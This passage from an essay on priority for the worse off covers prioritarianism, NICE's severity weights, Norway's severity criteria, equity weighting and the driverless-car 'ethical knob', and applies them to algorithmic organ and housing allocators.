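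Persson's more serious complaint is that prioritarianism favors what he calls welfare diffusion, which means spreading a quantity of welfare over as many recipients as possible, until each gets a minimal benefit. At γ = 0.5, four people at 25 score twice as much as one person at 100. This is disturbing if the other three people would not otherwise exist, but it is ordinary redistribution if they are already on the waiting list with nothing. An organ or housing allocator works with people who already exist, so the objection barely applies to it.

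### One patient and a risk

In *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009) argue against the Priority View with a case about a single patient. A young adult will soon develop one of two impairments, with equal chances. The slight one would make it difficult to walk more than two kilometres. The very severe one would confine her to bed except when others helped her into a wheelchair. She has to take a treatment before anyone knows which impairment she will get. One treatment would cure the slight impairment. The other would improve the very severe one, so that she could sit up all day but would still need help to move about.

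Surveys suggest that people are indifferent between these treatments, which Otsuka and Voorhoeve take as evidence that the expected benefits are equal. They argue that a stranger choosing for a single patient may reasonably be indifferent too. They then imagine a group of people, half of whom will develop one impairment and half the other. Here the surveys show a preference for treating the severe cases. Otsuka and Voorhoeve agree, arguing that a person's chance of a gain can make up for her own risk of a loss, but her gain can't make up for someone else's loss. The Priority View, at least in its usual form, favours the treatment for the severe impairment in both cases, so they conclude that it is wrong about the single patient.

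Critics dispute the inference from what the patient prefers to what the stranger may do. Algander and Reisner say in *Prioritarianism and Single-Person Cases* (2016) that this inference begs the question, because prioritarians deny that maximising someone's expected welfare is always morally permissible. Porter doubts in *In Defence of the Priority View* (2012) that the survey evidence supports the inference, since rating how bad a condition would be for someone is different from judging how a third party ought to treat her. He finds it quite natural to protect the patient from the worst outcome even if she slightly prefers the other treatment.

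Parfit's own answer uses two strangers, Tom and Ted. One is at 10 and the other at 80, but we don't know which is which. We can raise whoever is at 10 to 20, or whoever is at 80 to 91. Helping the better-off man gives each of them the larger expected benefit, 5.5 against 5, but Otsuka agrees that we should still help the worse-off man. In a second case there is only Tom, who has an even chance of being at 10 or at 80. His chances and possible benefits are the same as before. If he could justly complain in the first case that we had passed him over when he was badly off, it is hard to see why he couldn't in the second.

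Otsuka defends the distinction in *Prioritarianism and the Measure of Utility*. He argues that when we can properly consider one person's fate in isolation, we may do what it would be rational for that person to prefer, and that rational preferences also measure how large each benefit is. The two sides therefore disagree about whether a risk to one person calls for the same weights as a conflict between people.

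A tool that recommends treatments for individual patients would have to take a position on this dispute. An allocator mostly doesn't, because its patients compete for the same kidney, and both sides give extra weight to the worse off when people compete. The dispute still matters for how an allocator should handle uncertainty. Algander and Reisner point out that a prioritarian who weights expected welfare, instead of the welfare in each outcome, can be indifferent between the two treatments, as the patient is.

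Otsuka and Voorhoeve want to replace the Priority View with a comparative view. With the economist Marc Fleurbaey, they hold that the strength of a person's claim depends on how much she could gain and on how well off she is compared with others whose interests conflict with hers. In *Restricted Prioritarianism or Competing Claims?*, Lange (2016) defends a modified version of this view and argues that it avoids the Levelling Down Objection. In the original version, a person has a claim only if her own welfare is at stake, so Ada would have no claim to Cleo's loss.

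In Lange's main example, a parent will have one of two pairs of twins, with equal chances, and can prepare to treat only one child, Anne from one pair or Chloe from the other. Treatment would raise either child from 0.5 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 is full health. Anne's twin would be much worse off than Anne, and Chloe's twin would be in full health. Lange thinks the parent should prepare for Chloe, who would be worse off than her twin even after treatment. On the Priority View, the choice makes no difference. No value of γ can reproduce Lange's judgement, because the Atkinson weight depends only on a person's own level. Lange's principle would be awkward for a public waiting list, though, since two equally sick patients with the same amount to gain could get different priority because of who else was on the list.

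Philosophers still argue about cases like these. In *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Those Who Could*, O'Brien (2026) discusses another of Otsuka's cases, in which prioritarianism gives an intuitive verdict that egalitarianism seems unable to match.

### An argument against both equality and priority

In *Against Equality and Priority* (2012), Huemer tries to show that neither equality nor priority has any weight. He compares three possible worlds on a welfare scale where a life at level 1 is barely worth living.

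| World | Who exists | Total welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 101 | 101 million | 101 |
| A+ | The same million at 102, and another million at 1 | 103 million | 51.5 |
| B | The same 2 million as in A+, all at 50 | 100 million | 50 |

Huemer argues that A+ is better than A, because the first million are better off and the second million would rather have a life barely worth living than none. He argues that A is better than B, because it has more welfare in total and on average and neither world has any inequality. If "better than" is transitive, A+ is also better than B. But A+ and B contain the same people, and in B they would be perfectly equal with only 3% less total welfare. Egalitarians and prioritarians usually favour that kind of trade.

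An egalitarian can reject the first premise and rank A above A+ because A has no inequality, but that means preferring a world that nobody in either group would choose. A prioritarian who adds up weighted welfare has to reject the second premise, because two million lives at 50 can outweigh one million at 101 once welfare at higher levels counts for less. A prioritarian who averages the weighted scores can keep the second premise, but then has to rank A+ below A and reject the first.

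The argument applies even to an allocator that never decides how many people exist. Its premises are about populations of different sizes, but its conclusion is about a fixed group, and anyone who denies the conclusion has to give up a premise. Someone who finds all the premises more credible than priority for the worse off ought to set γ at zero, while someone more confident in that priority can conclude that one of the premises about adding people is false. Huemer himself describes such questions as notoriously puzzling, so they are a weak basis for removing all priority for the worse off from a kidney queue.

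### What follows for a system's settings

Temkin, Parfit and Huemer agree that leveling down would be worse on balance, though they disagree about nearly everything else here. A regulator could therefore forbid it without choosing between their theories. Such a ban would rule out any objective that only minimises inequality, including the equal-shares scale on which Shi and colleagues scored language models, if a designer optimised for that alone. It would also rule out maximin without a further rule for ties.

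An auditor can check for leveling down by looking for a feasible allocation that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off than the one the system chose. If there is one, the system should switch to it or the operator should explain why not. For example, a housing office that discovers its ranking is discriminatory might have a good reason to leave flats empty for two weeks while it repairs the ranking. It refuses to hand out homes by an unjust procedure, which is different from valuing equality among the people left waiting. This reason is deontic, so the Levelling Down Objection doesn't apply to it. Parfit notes that fairness may also require a lottery when a good can't be divided. A lottery doesn't level down, because someone still receives the good.

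The utilitarian rule, leximin and the prioritarian rule at every γ pass the test, so it does not narrow the choice between P, Q and R.

Who counts as worse off is also unsettled. Parfit distinguishes being worse off over a whole life from being worse off at the moment, and he adds a separate view that the most urgent needs come first. Counting whole lives makes the man of 68 better off than the woman of 30, even if he is sicker today. Parfit sets this question aside by assuming that the measures agree in his examples, but an organ allocator has to choose one of them.

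### Whether disagreement favours local choice

Thoughtful people can know all these arguments and still want different values of γ. Letting each hospital or housing office choose its own value has some appeal, since a national rule would make everyone live under a contested moral view.

A local rule would also override some people, whatever γ the hospital picks, because patients on its waiting list disagree about priority much as people across the country do. Local choice would reduce the number of people who live under a rule they reject only if people with similar views used the same hospital, or could easily move to another. A housing co-operative whose members voted for its rule comes close to this, but patients who need dialysis three times a week usually have mixed views and can't easily change hospitals.

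Local choice also treats people differently in a way that is hard to justify to those who lose by it. Suppose two towns face the same options for Ada, Ben and Cleo, but one office sets γ at 1 and the other sets it at 4. Cleo gets 70 in the first town and 40 in the second, only because the two managers hold different opinions. If the second town had fewer homes or less reliable data, its office could at least give her a reason that concerned her situation. Huemer observes that people on the political left tend to find equality and priority much more plausible than people on the right do. If that is true of managers, Cleo's prospects will depend partly on the politics of whoever runs her local office.

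A procedure for settling such disputes can claim to be fair to both sides only if people who hold the competing views can actually argue for them. Philosophers have sometimes hoped to settle them instead by asking which rule people would choose in their own interest if they had an equal chance of being anyone affected. But Parfit points out that combining self-interest with impartiality comes very close to utilitarianism by construction, so a prioritarian has no reason to accept the result.

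In such a procedure, a public body needs to publish the proposed rule and the reasons for it, hear from those who stand to lose, and allow for revision. This won't end the disagreement, since a majority may care little about a small group of very sick patients, and people can disagree about the procedure as well as about γ. But someone who loses under a rule that was adopted openly and might still change has more reason to put up with it than someone who loses because of a manager's private judgement.

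The public body can be local. If a town council owns the homes and the applicants are the town's residents, an open decision by the council answers the objection to a manager's private choice. Where hospitals share a pool of organs, one hospital's choice of γ can deprive another hospital's patient of a kidney, though that patient had no say in the choice, so the decision should cover everyone who draws on the pool.

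## How health services set weights for equity

National health services face the disagreement about priority every time they decide whether to pay for a new drug. Several have had to choose numerical weights, and how they did so shows how much of the choice is ethics and how much is budgeting.

Most health services start from the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A year in perfect health counts as 1 and being dead counts as 0, so five years at 0.6 make 3 QALYs. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) issues binding guidance on which medicines the health service must fund, and it prefers to get the values between 0 and 1 from a questionnaire called the EQ-5D. People rate their problems with mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. A "value set", built from a survey of the public, then converts the answers into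 a single number, as NICE explains in a 2026 consultation.

NICE divides the extra cost of a treatment by the extra QALYs it brings. A drug that costs £20,000 more than current care and adds half a QALY costs £40,000 per QALY. NICE now compares that figure with a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000. A health service would get the most QALYs from its budget by funding treatments in order of cost per QALY, lowest first, until the money ran out. This is the utilitarian rule with welfare measured in QALYs.

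The threshold matters because the budget is fixed, so money for a new drug comes out of other patients' care. Suppose the service can produce a QALY elsewhere for £20,000. For each QALY it buys at £35,000, other patients then lose 1.75 QALYs. Nobody can identify these patients, because NICE doesn't know which services are cut.

The way questionnaire answers are converted to numbers can change who benefits, even before equity is considered. In August 2026 NICE adopted a new value set for a more detailed version of the questionnaire. When NICE tested it on past appraisals, changing only this conversion, the cost per QALY of cancer medicines fell by a median of 12%. For medicines that treat other conditions without lengthening life, such as migraine and psoriasis drugs, it rose by a median of 59%. The second figure comes from only ten appraisals, most with very small QALY gains, and NICE expects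 little effect on access because small price cuts could offset the increase.

### NICE's severity weights

Since 2022 NICE has multiplied the QALYs from some treatments by 1.2 or 1.7, depending on how much future health the condition takes away. Wailoo (2024), in *Technical Support Document 23*, a guide updated in September 2026, sets out the calculation. Let Qh be the QALYs that people of the same age and sex can expect over the rest of their lives, and Qc the QALYs that patients can expect under current care. Then:

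- Absolute shortfall = Qh − Qc
- Proportional shortfall = (Qh − Qc) / Qh

The multiplier is 1.2 if the absolute shortfall is between 12 and 18 QALYs or the proportional shortfall is between 0.85 and 0.95. It is 1.7 if the absolute shortfall reaches 18 QALYs or the proportional shortfall reaches 0.95. NICE uses whichever measure gives the higher weight. It discounts future years in both measures by 3.5% a year, so a year of healthy life 40 years from now counts for about a quarter as much as one today.

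The patients in Wailoo's worked example have an average age of 62, and a third are women. Under the new value set, they can expect 6.03 discounted QALYs, compared with 12.69 for similar people in the general population. The first row below shows this case, and the other rows show the same patients with a worse outlook. The last column gives the most that NICE could accept, at the top of its threshold range, for a drug that adds half a QALY.

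| QALYs under current care | Absolute shortfall | Proportional shortfall | Weight | Highest extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.03 | 6.66 | 0.525 | 1 | £17,500 |
| 1.91 | 10.78 | 0.849 | 1 | £17,500 |
| 1.90 | 10.79 | 0.850 | 1.2 | £21,000 |
| 0.60 | 12.09 | 0.953 | 1.7 | £29,750 |

The £20,000 drug fails in the first two rows and passes in the last two. The patients' outlook differs by about four days of healthy life between the second and third rows.

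NICE's weighting gives priority to the worse off, but it differs from the prioritarian rule in the Ada, Ben and Cleo example. The Atkinson weight falls smoothly as welfare rises, whereas NICE's changes in steps. NICE also applies one multiplier to the whole gain, so if a drug cured these patients, the last QALY, gained when they were nearly well, would get the same weight as the first. NICE counts only future health, so a patient disabled since birth and one who was healthy until last month have the same shortfall if their prospects are the same. NICE therefore answers Parfit's question about whole lives by ignoring the past.

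Using two measures also makes a patient's weight depend partly on age. Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues, in *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights*, calculated that children of 5 could expect more than 12.5 discounted QALYs under current care and still qualify for the 1.2 multiplier, because they would be losing 12, about half of their expected future health. The 62-year-old patients in the first row also lose about half of theirs but get no extra weight. In the pre-2022 appraisals that Wailoo and colleagues analysed, every decision with an absolute shortfall above 18 involved patients who started treatment before the age of 20. The proportional measure gives older patients another way to qualify, but only if they stand to lose nearly all of their expected future health.

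### Where 1.2 and 1.7 came from

The severity weights replaced an end-of-life rule, which multiplied QALYs by about 1.7 for treatments that added at least three months to the lives of patients with less than two years to live. NICE wanted to help people with a wider range of severe conditions without raising the total bill, so it used 364 past decisions to choose cut-offs and multipliers that kept the average weight per decision the same.

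The numbers have met that standard. Wailoo and colleagues found an average weight of 1.116 across 464 decisions before the change and 1.125 across 91 decisions after it. But the method treats every decision as equally expensive, so it could miss a large rise in spending on one very common condition.

The change still left some patients worse off. Of the earlier decisions, 17.5% had met the end-of-life rule. The new system would have given these an average weight of 1.28, down from about 1.7, while the average for the others would have risen from 1 to 1.08. NICE later applied a severity weight to Enhertu, a drug for advanced breast cancer that about 1,000 women in England and Wales might have received, but still turned it down. Critics blamed the new system. NICE replied that the price was too high and that nobody can assume the drug would have got the full 1.7 under the old rule.

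A budget constraint can't show that 1.7 is the right weight for a severe illness, because many other combinations of cut-offs and multipliers would have kept the same average. NICE acknowledges in a board paper that society's preferences about the size of the weight need more research, and the evidence so far doesn't fit the present cut-offs very well. *Understanding Societal Preferences for Priority by Disease Severity in England and Wales* surveyed 990 people and found that the median value of a health gain rose with severity up to a proportional shortfall of about 65%, then levelled off. NICE's proportional measure adds no weight below 85%, so it distinguishes between levels of severity only in the range where the median value was flat.

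If the cut-offs moved down to 65% and half of all decisions qualified for extra weight, a single multiplier of about 1.23 would bring the average weight up to the permitted 1.116, so the most severely ill would lose most of their advantage. NICE's *Questions from the public* (2026) reports that a larger study of preferences began its main phase in January 2026 and should finish by the end of 2027. Its results could inform the weights, which for now are based on a spending target.

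NICE departs further from equal weights for ultra-rare diseases than it does for severity. It uses a threshold of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY for medicines that treat these diseases, because such drugs are hard to develop and test in small populations. NICE can therefore accept a price per QALY several times higher for these patients than for equally ill patients with a more common disease. A prioritarian couldn't justify this difference by how badly off the patients are. The higher threshold is meant to encourage drug development, but it has the same effect on the budget as a very large equity weight.

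### Who signs off the numbers in England

Ministers now control the threshold, while NICE controls the severity weights. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) describes a new power for ministers to direct NICE on the threshold, and removes NICE's duty to consult on changes to its methods that follow from such a direction. The government argues that elected politicians should set the threshold because it determines how much of the health budget goes to new treatments. NICE keeps control of its other methods so that it can set them independently and on the evidence.

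Of 203 respondents to the government's consultation, 76% opposed dropping the duty to consult. Respondents chose to take part, so the figure doesn't measure public opinion, but their objections deserve an answer. The government replied that NICE couldn't meaningfully consult on a number that ministers had already decided. It did not explain why ministers shouldn't have to consult instead, except to say that they intend to engage "as appropriate". According to UK Parliament records, the joint committee that checks such regulations drew both Houses' attention to an "unusual or unexpected use of the enabling power".

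The two decisions are also not fully separate, because the threshold is multiplied by the severity weight. OHE's *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold* gives the old range as £20,000 to £30,000. When ministers raised the top of the range by £5,000, the limit for the most severe conditions rose by £8,500, from £51,000 to £59,500, even though the severity weights stayed the same.

Drug companies also have some influence. The estimate of QALYs under current care comes from the economic model submitted for each appraisal, often by the drug's maker, which gains if the estimate is low. An independent committee must decide whether to believe it. Wailoo recommends a public dataset of every shortfall estimate that NICE has accepted, so that committees can compare a new estimate with earlier ones for the same disease.

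### Norway's choice of what counts as severe

Norway applies three criteria across its health service: the benefit of a treatment, the resources it uses and the severity of the condition. The more severe the condition, the more the service will pay for a given benefit. The government is keeping all three criteria and the use of QALYs, which Norwegians call "good life years", according to *Innstilling fra helse- og omsorgskomiteen om Helse for alle*, a parliamentary committee's 2025 report on priority setting.

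Norwegians argued in public for years about how to define severity. In 2014 a commission led by the physician and ethicist Ole Norheim proposed counting health lost over a whole life, which met strong resistance. A second group, led by the economist Jon Magnussen, compared several measures, including these three, and recommended absolute shortfall in its 2015 report to the government.

Two invented patients show the difference. A woman of 70 has lost 20 good years to a lifelong disability, and a new illness will take 8 of the 10 she has left. A man of 20 has always been healthy, and his illness will take 15 of his remaining 55.

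| Measure | Woman of 70 | Man of 20 | More severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute shortfall | 8 | 15 | Man |
| Proportional shortfall | 0.80 | 0.27 | Woman |
| Health lost over the whole life | 28 | 15 | Woman |

The man has priority under Norway's measure. NICE would also consider the proportional figure, but on these undiscounted numbers the woman's is just below NICE's cut-off.

Absolute shortfall applies to groups of patients. For individuals, Norwegian clinicians use a verbal description of severity that covers the risk of death or lost function, how much function the patient has already lost, and pain or distress. They don't have to calculate how many QALYs the patient will lose. This leaves them some discretion, but it also lets them avoid treating a group average as a fact about one patient.

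The Norwegian process also rules out some reasons for giving patients priority. A majority of the committee feared that giving much weight to effects on society, such as getting patients back to work, would disadvantage people with permanent disabilities or conditions that don't affect employment. A model trained to maximise economic benefit would give these patients lower priority, so a regulator would need to forbid that explicitly.

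Parliament's committee heard from 28 organisations and received 30 written submissions, but members from three opposition parties complained that the government had published its plan so late that there was little time for debate. Norway has since set up a national council on priority setting, which Norheim now leads, according to the University of Bergen. The council advises the government but doesn't set the weights. The threshold came up again in 2026, when Stortinget recorded a warning from the employers' association Spekter that nobody should change it before understanding the cost and paying for it in full.

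### Weights for social groups

Severity weights favour people with severe illnesses whatever their background, so they don't specifically address the tendency of poorer people to live shorter and less healthy lives. Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis tries to account for this inequality. An analyst first estimates lifetime health for each social group, such as the poorest and richest fifths of the population. The analyst then estimates how many QALYs a programme would add for each group and how many each would lose when its cost displaces other care. Finally, the analyst scores the resulting distributions of health with a rule that has an inequality-aversion parameter, which is γ in Atkinson's rule.

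Suppose people in a poorer group can expect 62 healthy years and people in a richer group of the same size can expect 74. A small gain to the poorer group then counts (74/62)^γ times as much as the same gain to the richer one, which is 1.19 times at γ = 1, 1.7 times at γ = 3 and almost 6 times at γ = 10. Because the groups' healthy life expectancies are fairly close, even a γ that would look extreme for Ada, Ben and Cleo produces moderate weights here. A γ taken from this kind of study would be far too strong for a waiting list on which one person has ten times the welfare of another.

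Now compare two screening programmes that cost the same. Each displaces 600 QALYs of other care, split equally between the groups.

| | Richer group | Poorer group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A, before displaced care | +1,000 | +400 | +1,400 |
| Programme A, net | +700 | +100 | +800 |
| Programme B, before displaced care | +300 | +900 | +1,200 |
| Programme B, net | 0 | +600 | +600 |

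The utilitarian rule selects A. B gives the poorer group 500 more QALYs and the richer group 700 fewer, so B ranks higher once a QALY gained by the poorer group counts for more than 1.4 times as much as one gained by the richer group. This happens when γ exceeds about 1.9. The two programmes could offer the same test with different invitations, one by post and one with follow-up visits in poor neighbourhoods.

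Which group loses the displaced care matters as much as γ. If the poorer group lost all of it, A would leave that group 200 QALYs worse off than having no programme. A would still raise the total by 800 QALYs, and a prioritarian would reject it only if γ were above about 9. An analysis that reported only A's benefits would show gains for both groups.

The method handles scores near zero better than an organ allocator could, because it scores average lifetime health for large groups. No group's average is near zero, so the Atkinson formula is always defined. But people within a group differ, so a poor patient with rich neighbours may get the richer group's weight, and two people with very different lives may get the same weight.

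England has been cautious about giving equity a fixed multiplier. NICE can accept a higher price when a disease involves significant health inequalities, and it cites a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease as an example. According to Wailoo, severity is the only factor that NICE's 2022 manual both defined quantitatively and gave a weight. Committees weigh the other factors by judgement, so it is harder for outsiders to tell how much a social inequality counted in any one decision.

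### Neighbourhood disadvantage in the pandemic

During the COVID-19 pandemic, some American states and hospitals had to act quickly on social disadvantage. Many hospitals planned to ration ventilators and intensive care by organ failure score, giving priority to the patients most likely to survive. Badalov, Blackler and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 double jeopardy*, argue that such scoring penalises some people twice. Poor housing, poor access to care and dangerous jobs give them more chronic illness and more exposure to the virus, and the chronic illness then lowers their priority for treatment. Badalov and colleagues report that the COVID-19 death rate was 1.9 times as high for Black Americans as for white Americans, 2.3 times as high for Hispanic Americans and 2.4 times as high for American Indians and Alaska Natives.

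One way to compensate is to use an area disadvantage index, which ranks neighbourhoods by measures such as income, education and housing. Officials then send more of a scarce good to the lowest-ranked neighbourhoods. In March 2021 California began reserving 40% of its vaccine doses for areas in the lowest quarter of such an index. If those areas held a quarter of the population, they got twice as many doses per person as the rest of the state.

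Sending twice the doses to a neighbourhood gives poor people a much smaller advantage. If 60% of residents in the favoured areas are poor, and 15% elsewhere, then poor people make up 26% of the population, and 43% of them live outside the favoured areas. If everyone within an area has the same chance of a dose, California's policy would raise poor people's share of the vaccine from 26% to 33%. If richer residents booked appointments faster, the gain would be smaller or might vanish. An evaluation therefore has to record who received the doses, because delivery figures alone would make the policy look about as strong as its designers intended.

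Indices require only an address, so officials don't have to ask each person about income, and they can favour disadvantaged communities without using race. Badalov and colleagues describe a proposal that goes further, a "give back" score that would adjust a patient's priority for race, low income and neighbourhood. It would make a 45-year-old Black man eligible for intensive care when the ordinary score would not. They doubt that any such correction is enough, because most of the damage happens before a patient reaches hospital. That is true, but it is a weak reason to leave a score uncorrected if the score adds to the damage.

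### What a fair procedure can decide

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed a way to make such limits legitimate even when people disagree about them. They developed it with American health insurers in mind and called it "accountability for reasonableness". It has four conditions:

- Publicity: the decision and its reasons are open to everyone.
- Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people can accept as relevant to meeting health needs with limited resources.
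- Appeal: people can challenge a decision, and the institution can revise it in the light of new evidence or arguments.
- Enforcement: somebody makes sure that the institution meets the other three.

In the 1960s, a committee in Seattle decided which patients would get dialysis. Das quotes a historical account that it relied heavily on social worth and economic status, "reflecting their own values and biases". A public rationale would have exposed those reasons, and the relevance condition would have excluded them. The Norwegian majority's objection to ranking patients by productivity is a modern use of the same condition.

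NICE does fairly well on publicity, since anyone can look up its cut-offs and reproduce a shortfall with a free calculator. But the appraisals also rely on confidential commercial information, and it was only because Wailoo and colleagues had access to it that they could test whether the weights were working. NICE's record on appeals is more mixed. When the threshold rose in 2026, NICE did not reopen the drugs it had rejected under the old one. A company can request a new appraisal if it has a good reason, such as significant new evidence, so patients who might now get a drug depend on its maker to request one.

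The usual criticism is that the four conditions don't determine a weight. Fair-minded people can accept severity as a relevant reason and still disagree about whether it justifies a multiplier of 1.2 or 3. Three regulators could follow the procedure perfectly with Ada, Ben and Cleo, choose P, Q and R respectively, and each publish a respectable rationale. The number has to come from something else, such as a vote, a survey, a minister or, in NICE's case, a budget.

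This criticism is correct, but the conditions are still useful. They can rule out a weight that nobody will defend in public and reveal when a number came from a programmer's default. They also let people who lose a decision return with better evidence. But a designer can't cite a fair process as proof that γ = 1 is correct.

### Different goods, different principles

In his account of local justice, Elster explains why institutions needn't all use the same rule. Organ programmes often put the sickest first, battlefield medics favour those who will gain most from treatment, and other bodies have used queues, quotas or lotteries. Das applies this account to algorithms and argues that designers should learn from these practices before using a welfare formula from economics textbooks.

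One of Das's examples is the waiting list for organs. Transplanting people before they become very ill might produce better results overall, but programmes often favour the sickest, partly because people would otherwise feel that society could abandon them, and that feeling is itself harmful. In an emergency, hospitals instead pass over patients who are too ill to save. Das cites his work with Nguyen and Garnett, which may help explain the difference. They measured the "price of fairness", the efficiency lost by following a given principle, and found that it was often lower for giving the good to whoever gains most than for putting the most vulnerable first.

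Using different principles for different goods can be legitimate because a kidney and a flat differ in what they do for people, how many there are and what happens to those who wait. The homes allocated by the two housing offices that treated Cleo differently didn't differ in these ways, so local justice doesn't justify the difference in treatment.

Das also notes that judging each institution separately is dangerous because decisions that are each fair locally can add up to serious harm for one group. A man with diabetes and little money might have a low survival score for a kidney, a low priority for a ventilator and no place in a housing scheme that favours applicants with orderly paperwork. Each designer could defend its own rule, but none would see the combined effect. Only a body that can examine several allocators together could notice the pattern.

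### From categories of patient to named people

A regulator of AI allocators can borrow several practices from these health services. It can publish the scale, the cut-offs and the weights separately, with worked cases that outsiders can reproduce. It can forbid certain reasons, such as future earnings, and keep a public record of accepted estimates. It can also recalculate who qualifies when the scale changes, as NICE did with its new value set.

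The numbers themselves don't transfer so well, because bodies like NICE mostly set rules for categories of treatment and patient. Suppose half the patients of 62 with some disease can expect 0.5 QALYs and half can expect 3.5. The average is 2, so the proportional shortfall is 0.84 and a drug for the disease gets no extra weight. An allocator that applied the same table to each person would give the first half a multiplier of 1.7 and the second half a multiplier of 1. NICE has not decided that individuals should be treated this way, and it did not intend the cut-offs for that use.

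Sharp cut-offs are also more dangerous at this level. NICE made 48 appraisal decisions in 2023, so a committee can closely examine any estimate near a cut-off. A housing allocator might process that many applicants in a morning, and a caseworker who knew the cut-off could get a favoured family over it by changing one answer. If the weight changed gradually, a small exaggeration would help the family less.

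An allocator also can't choose its weights as NICE did. NICE could ask which multipliers would keep spending constant, because a higher weight means buying more of some treatments. A hospital with ten kidneys will use ten kidneys whatever γ is, so its budget gives it no basis for choosing a value. It has to defend its choice on moral grounds or find a body with the authority to decide. Organ schemes that rank named patients, such as Britain's for livers and America's for lungs, have had to deal with this problem.

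A health service that rejects a drug can also approve it later for every eligible patient if the maker agrees to lower the price. Negotiation can't produce another kidney for a patient ranked eleventh for ten, so moving her up means moving someone else down. Norway plans to let clinically exceptional patients have treatments that the service hasn't approved for their group, with the cost spread across the health budget. An operator who makes the same kind of exception on a transplant list takes the kidney from the tenth patient, whom the operator can identify by name.

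## Leaving the rule to operators

Operators already make exceptions to allocation rules, and there is a reasonable case for letting them set the rule as well, starting with their local knowledge. A transplant doctor may see that itching keeps a patient awake every night, though her blood tests look fairly good. A housing officer may learn that an applicant is sleeping on a violent ex-partner's sofa. If the form has no box for such facts, they can affect the outcome only through someone who knows them.

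But these are facts about how badly off people are and how much they would gain. The doctor can't work out from them how much extra weight the worse off should get, so they are a stronger reason to let her correct the allocator's data than to let her choose γ.

A surgeon also has to perform the operation and explain it to the patient, and it is hard to hold her responsible for a choice she had no power to change. If every hospital uses a single formula, any mistake in it affects every patient at once. If several hospitals used different rules, each mistake would do less damage. They could also compare results, but they would first have to agree on which results count, which would bring back much of the dispute about welfare. Operators can also quickly help people whom a central formula serves badly, whereas amending the formula might take years.

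### The dial in the car

Philosophers and lawyers had a version of this argument about driverless cars, where someone has to decide in advance whose safety the car puts first in an unavoidable crash. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, explored giving that decision to the passenger. The passenger uses a dial to give their own life a weight between 0 and 1, and a stranger's life gets the remainder. The car multiplies each weight by that person's chance of death and takes the course with the lower result.

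At a setting of 0.6, the passenger's life has a weight of 0.6 and a stranger's has a weight of 0.4, so the passenger's life counts 1.5 times as much. Suppose that swerving has a 0.5 chance of killing the passenger and going straight has a 0.9 chance of killing a pedestrian. The weighted risk is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for swerving and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for going straight, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 0.7, the weighted risk of going straight would be only 0.28 and the car would keep going. An impartial car would still swerve, so in that case the passenger's setting changes who faces the danger.

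A passenger who chose an extreme setting, valuing his own life at 99 times a stranger's, would have the car kill a pedestrian for certain to spare himself a 2% risk of death. Contissa and colleagues think that legislators or courts would have to limit how selfish a setting could be, and that insurers should charge more for selfish settings.

The dial favours the passenger because he is the passenger, however well off he is, so its number is not γ, and it leaves the aggregation rule open. Suppose going straight gives one pedestrian a 0.9 chance of dying, while swerving gives each of three passers-by a 0.6 chance. A car that minimises expected deaths goes straight, since 0.9 is less than 1.8, but one that applies maximin to each person's risk swerves, since the highest individual risk is then 0.6 instead of 0.9. Contissa and colleagues find the maximin answer counterintuitive. Someone who didn't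 know which of the four people they would be would face a 0.225 chance of death if the car went straight and 0.45 if it swerved. The passenger can't use the dial to choose between these rules, so somebody else has to choose.

The engineer and philosopher Jason Millar argues that a car that carries out moral choices is a proxy for a person, and that this person should be its user rather than its designer. In an essay that Hot Air excerpted as *You should have a say in your robot car's code of ethics* (2014), he draws on informed consent in medicine. He suggests that if a decision involves deep moral commitments and the manufacturer never got the user's consent, the law could treat that failure as a kind of product defect.

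The law on necessity gives some support to letting the passenger choose. Courts may excuse a driver who kills to save his own life, but a programmer who makes the same choice in an office is in no danger and may not be excused. As Contissa and colleagues point out, the dial returns the choice to the passenger, whom the law is more likely to excuse.

Gogoll and Müller argued for one mandatory setting for self-driving cars, because personal settings would probably create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, ten crashes a year force a car to kill either its one passenger or two pedestrians. Impartial cars sacrifice the passenger and selfish cars don't. If every resident has the same chance of being in each position, a resident's yearly risk of death is about 1% when all cars are impartial and 2% when all are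 selfish. But whatever the others choose, each resident can lower their own risk by about one percentage point by choosing a selfish car.

| The resident's own car | All other cars impartial | All other cars selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 1% | 3% |
| Selfish | 0% | 2% |

A selfish setting lowers the resident's own risk by one percentage point whatever the others do, but if everybody chooses it, everybody's risk is 2% instead of 1%. Surveys from 2015, which Contissa and colleagues cite, fit this pattern. Most people were comfortable with cars that minimise deaths but preferred to ride in one that protected its passengers, and most disliked the idea of a law imposing the impartial setting. This dislike is a problem for Gogoll and Müller, because if a mandatory setting kept people out of driverless cars that were much safer than human drivers, it could cause more deaths than it prevented.

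The philosopher Patrick Lin raised a different objection to the dial, about who is responsible for what the car does. A manufacturer can be blamed whether its car swerves to save five people and kills one, or goes straight and fails to save the five. It could avoid making that choice by letting customers set the dial, and customers seem willing. Lin (2014), in *Here's a Terrible Idea*, cites a survey in which 44% of respondents wanted a personal setting and 12% wanted the manufacturer to choose. Lin argues that even if the dial protects the company, users may then be solely responsible for what the car does. The company may not be protected either, since it built the dial that allows the choice. Contissa and colleagues agree with him that a manufacturer would be liable for offering an illegal setting.

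### When the operator has nothing at stake

Unlike a passenger, a housing officer or transplant doctor usually isn't choosing a setting that may save or end their own life, which undermines several of the arguments for a dial.

Contissa and colleagues consider a crash in which the passenger is safe either way and the car must hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by. In that case the dial has no effect, and the car minimises deaths. Like that passenger, the operator of an allocator almost always has nothing of her own at stake, so even a proposal designed to give users a choice would give her none.

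Surgery requires the patient's consent because the patient bears the risk, and the surgeon's willingness to operate is not enough. Applied to a waiting list, Millar's argument from informed consent is therefore a reason to ask the people on the list rather than the operator. Operators also cannot claim the excuse of necessity, because a caseworker's own life is not at stake when she sets γ.

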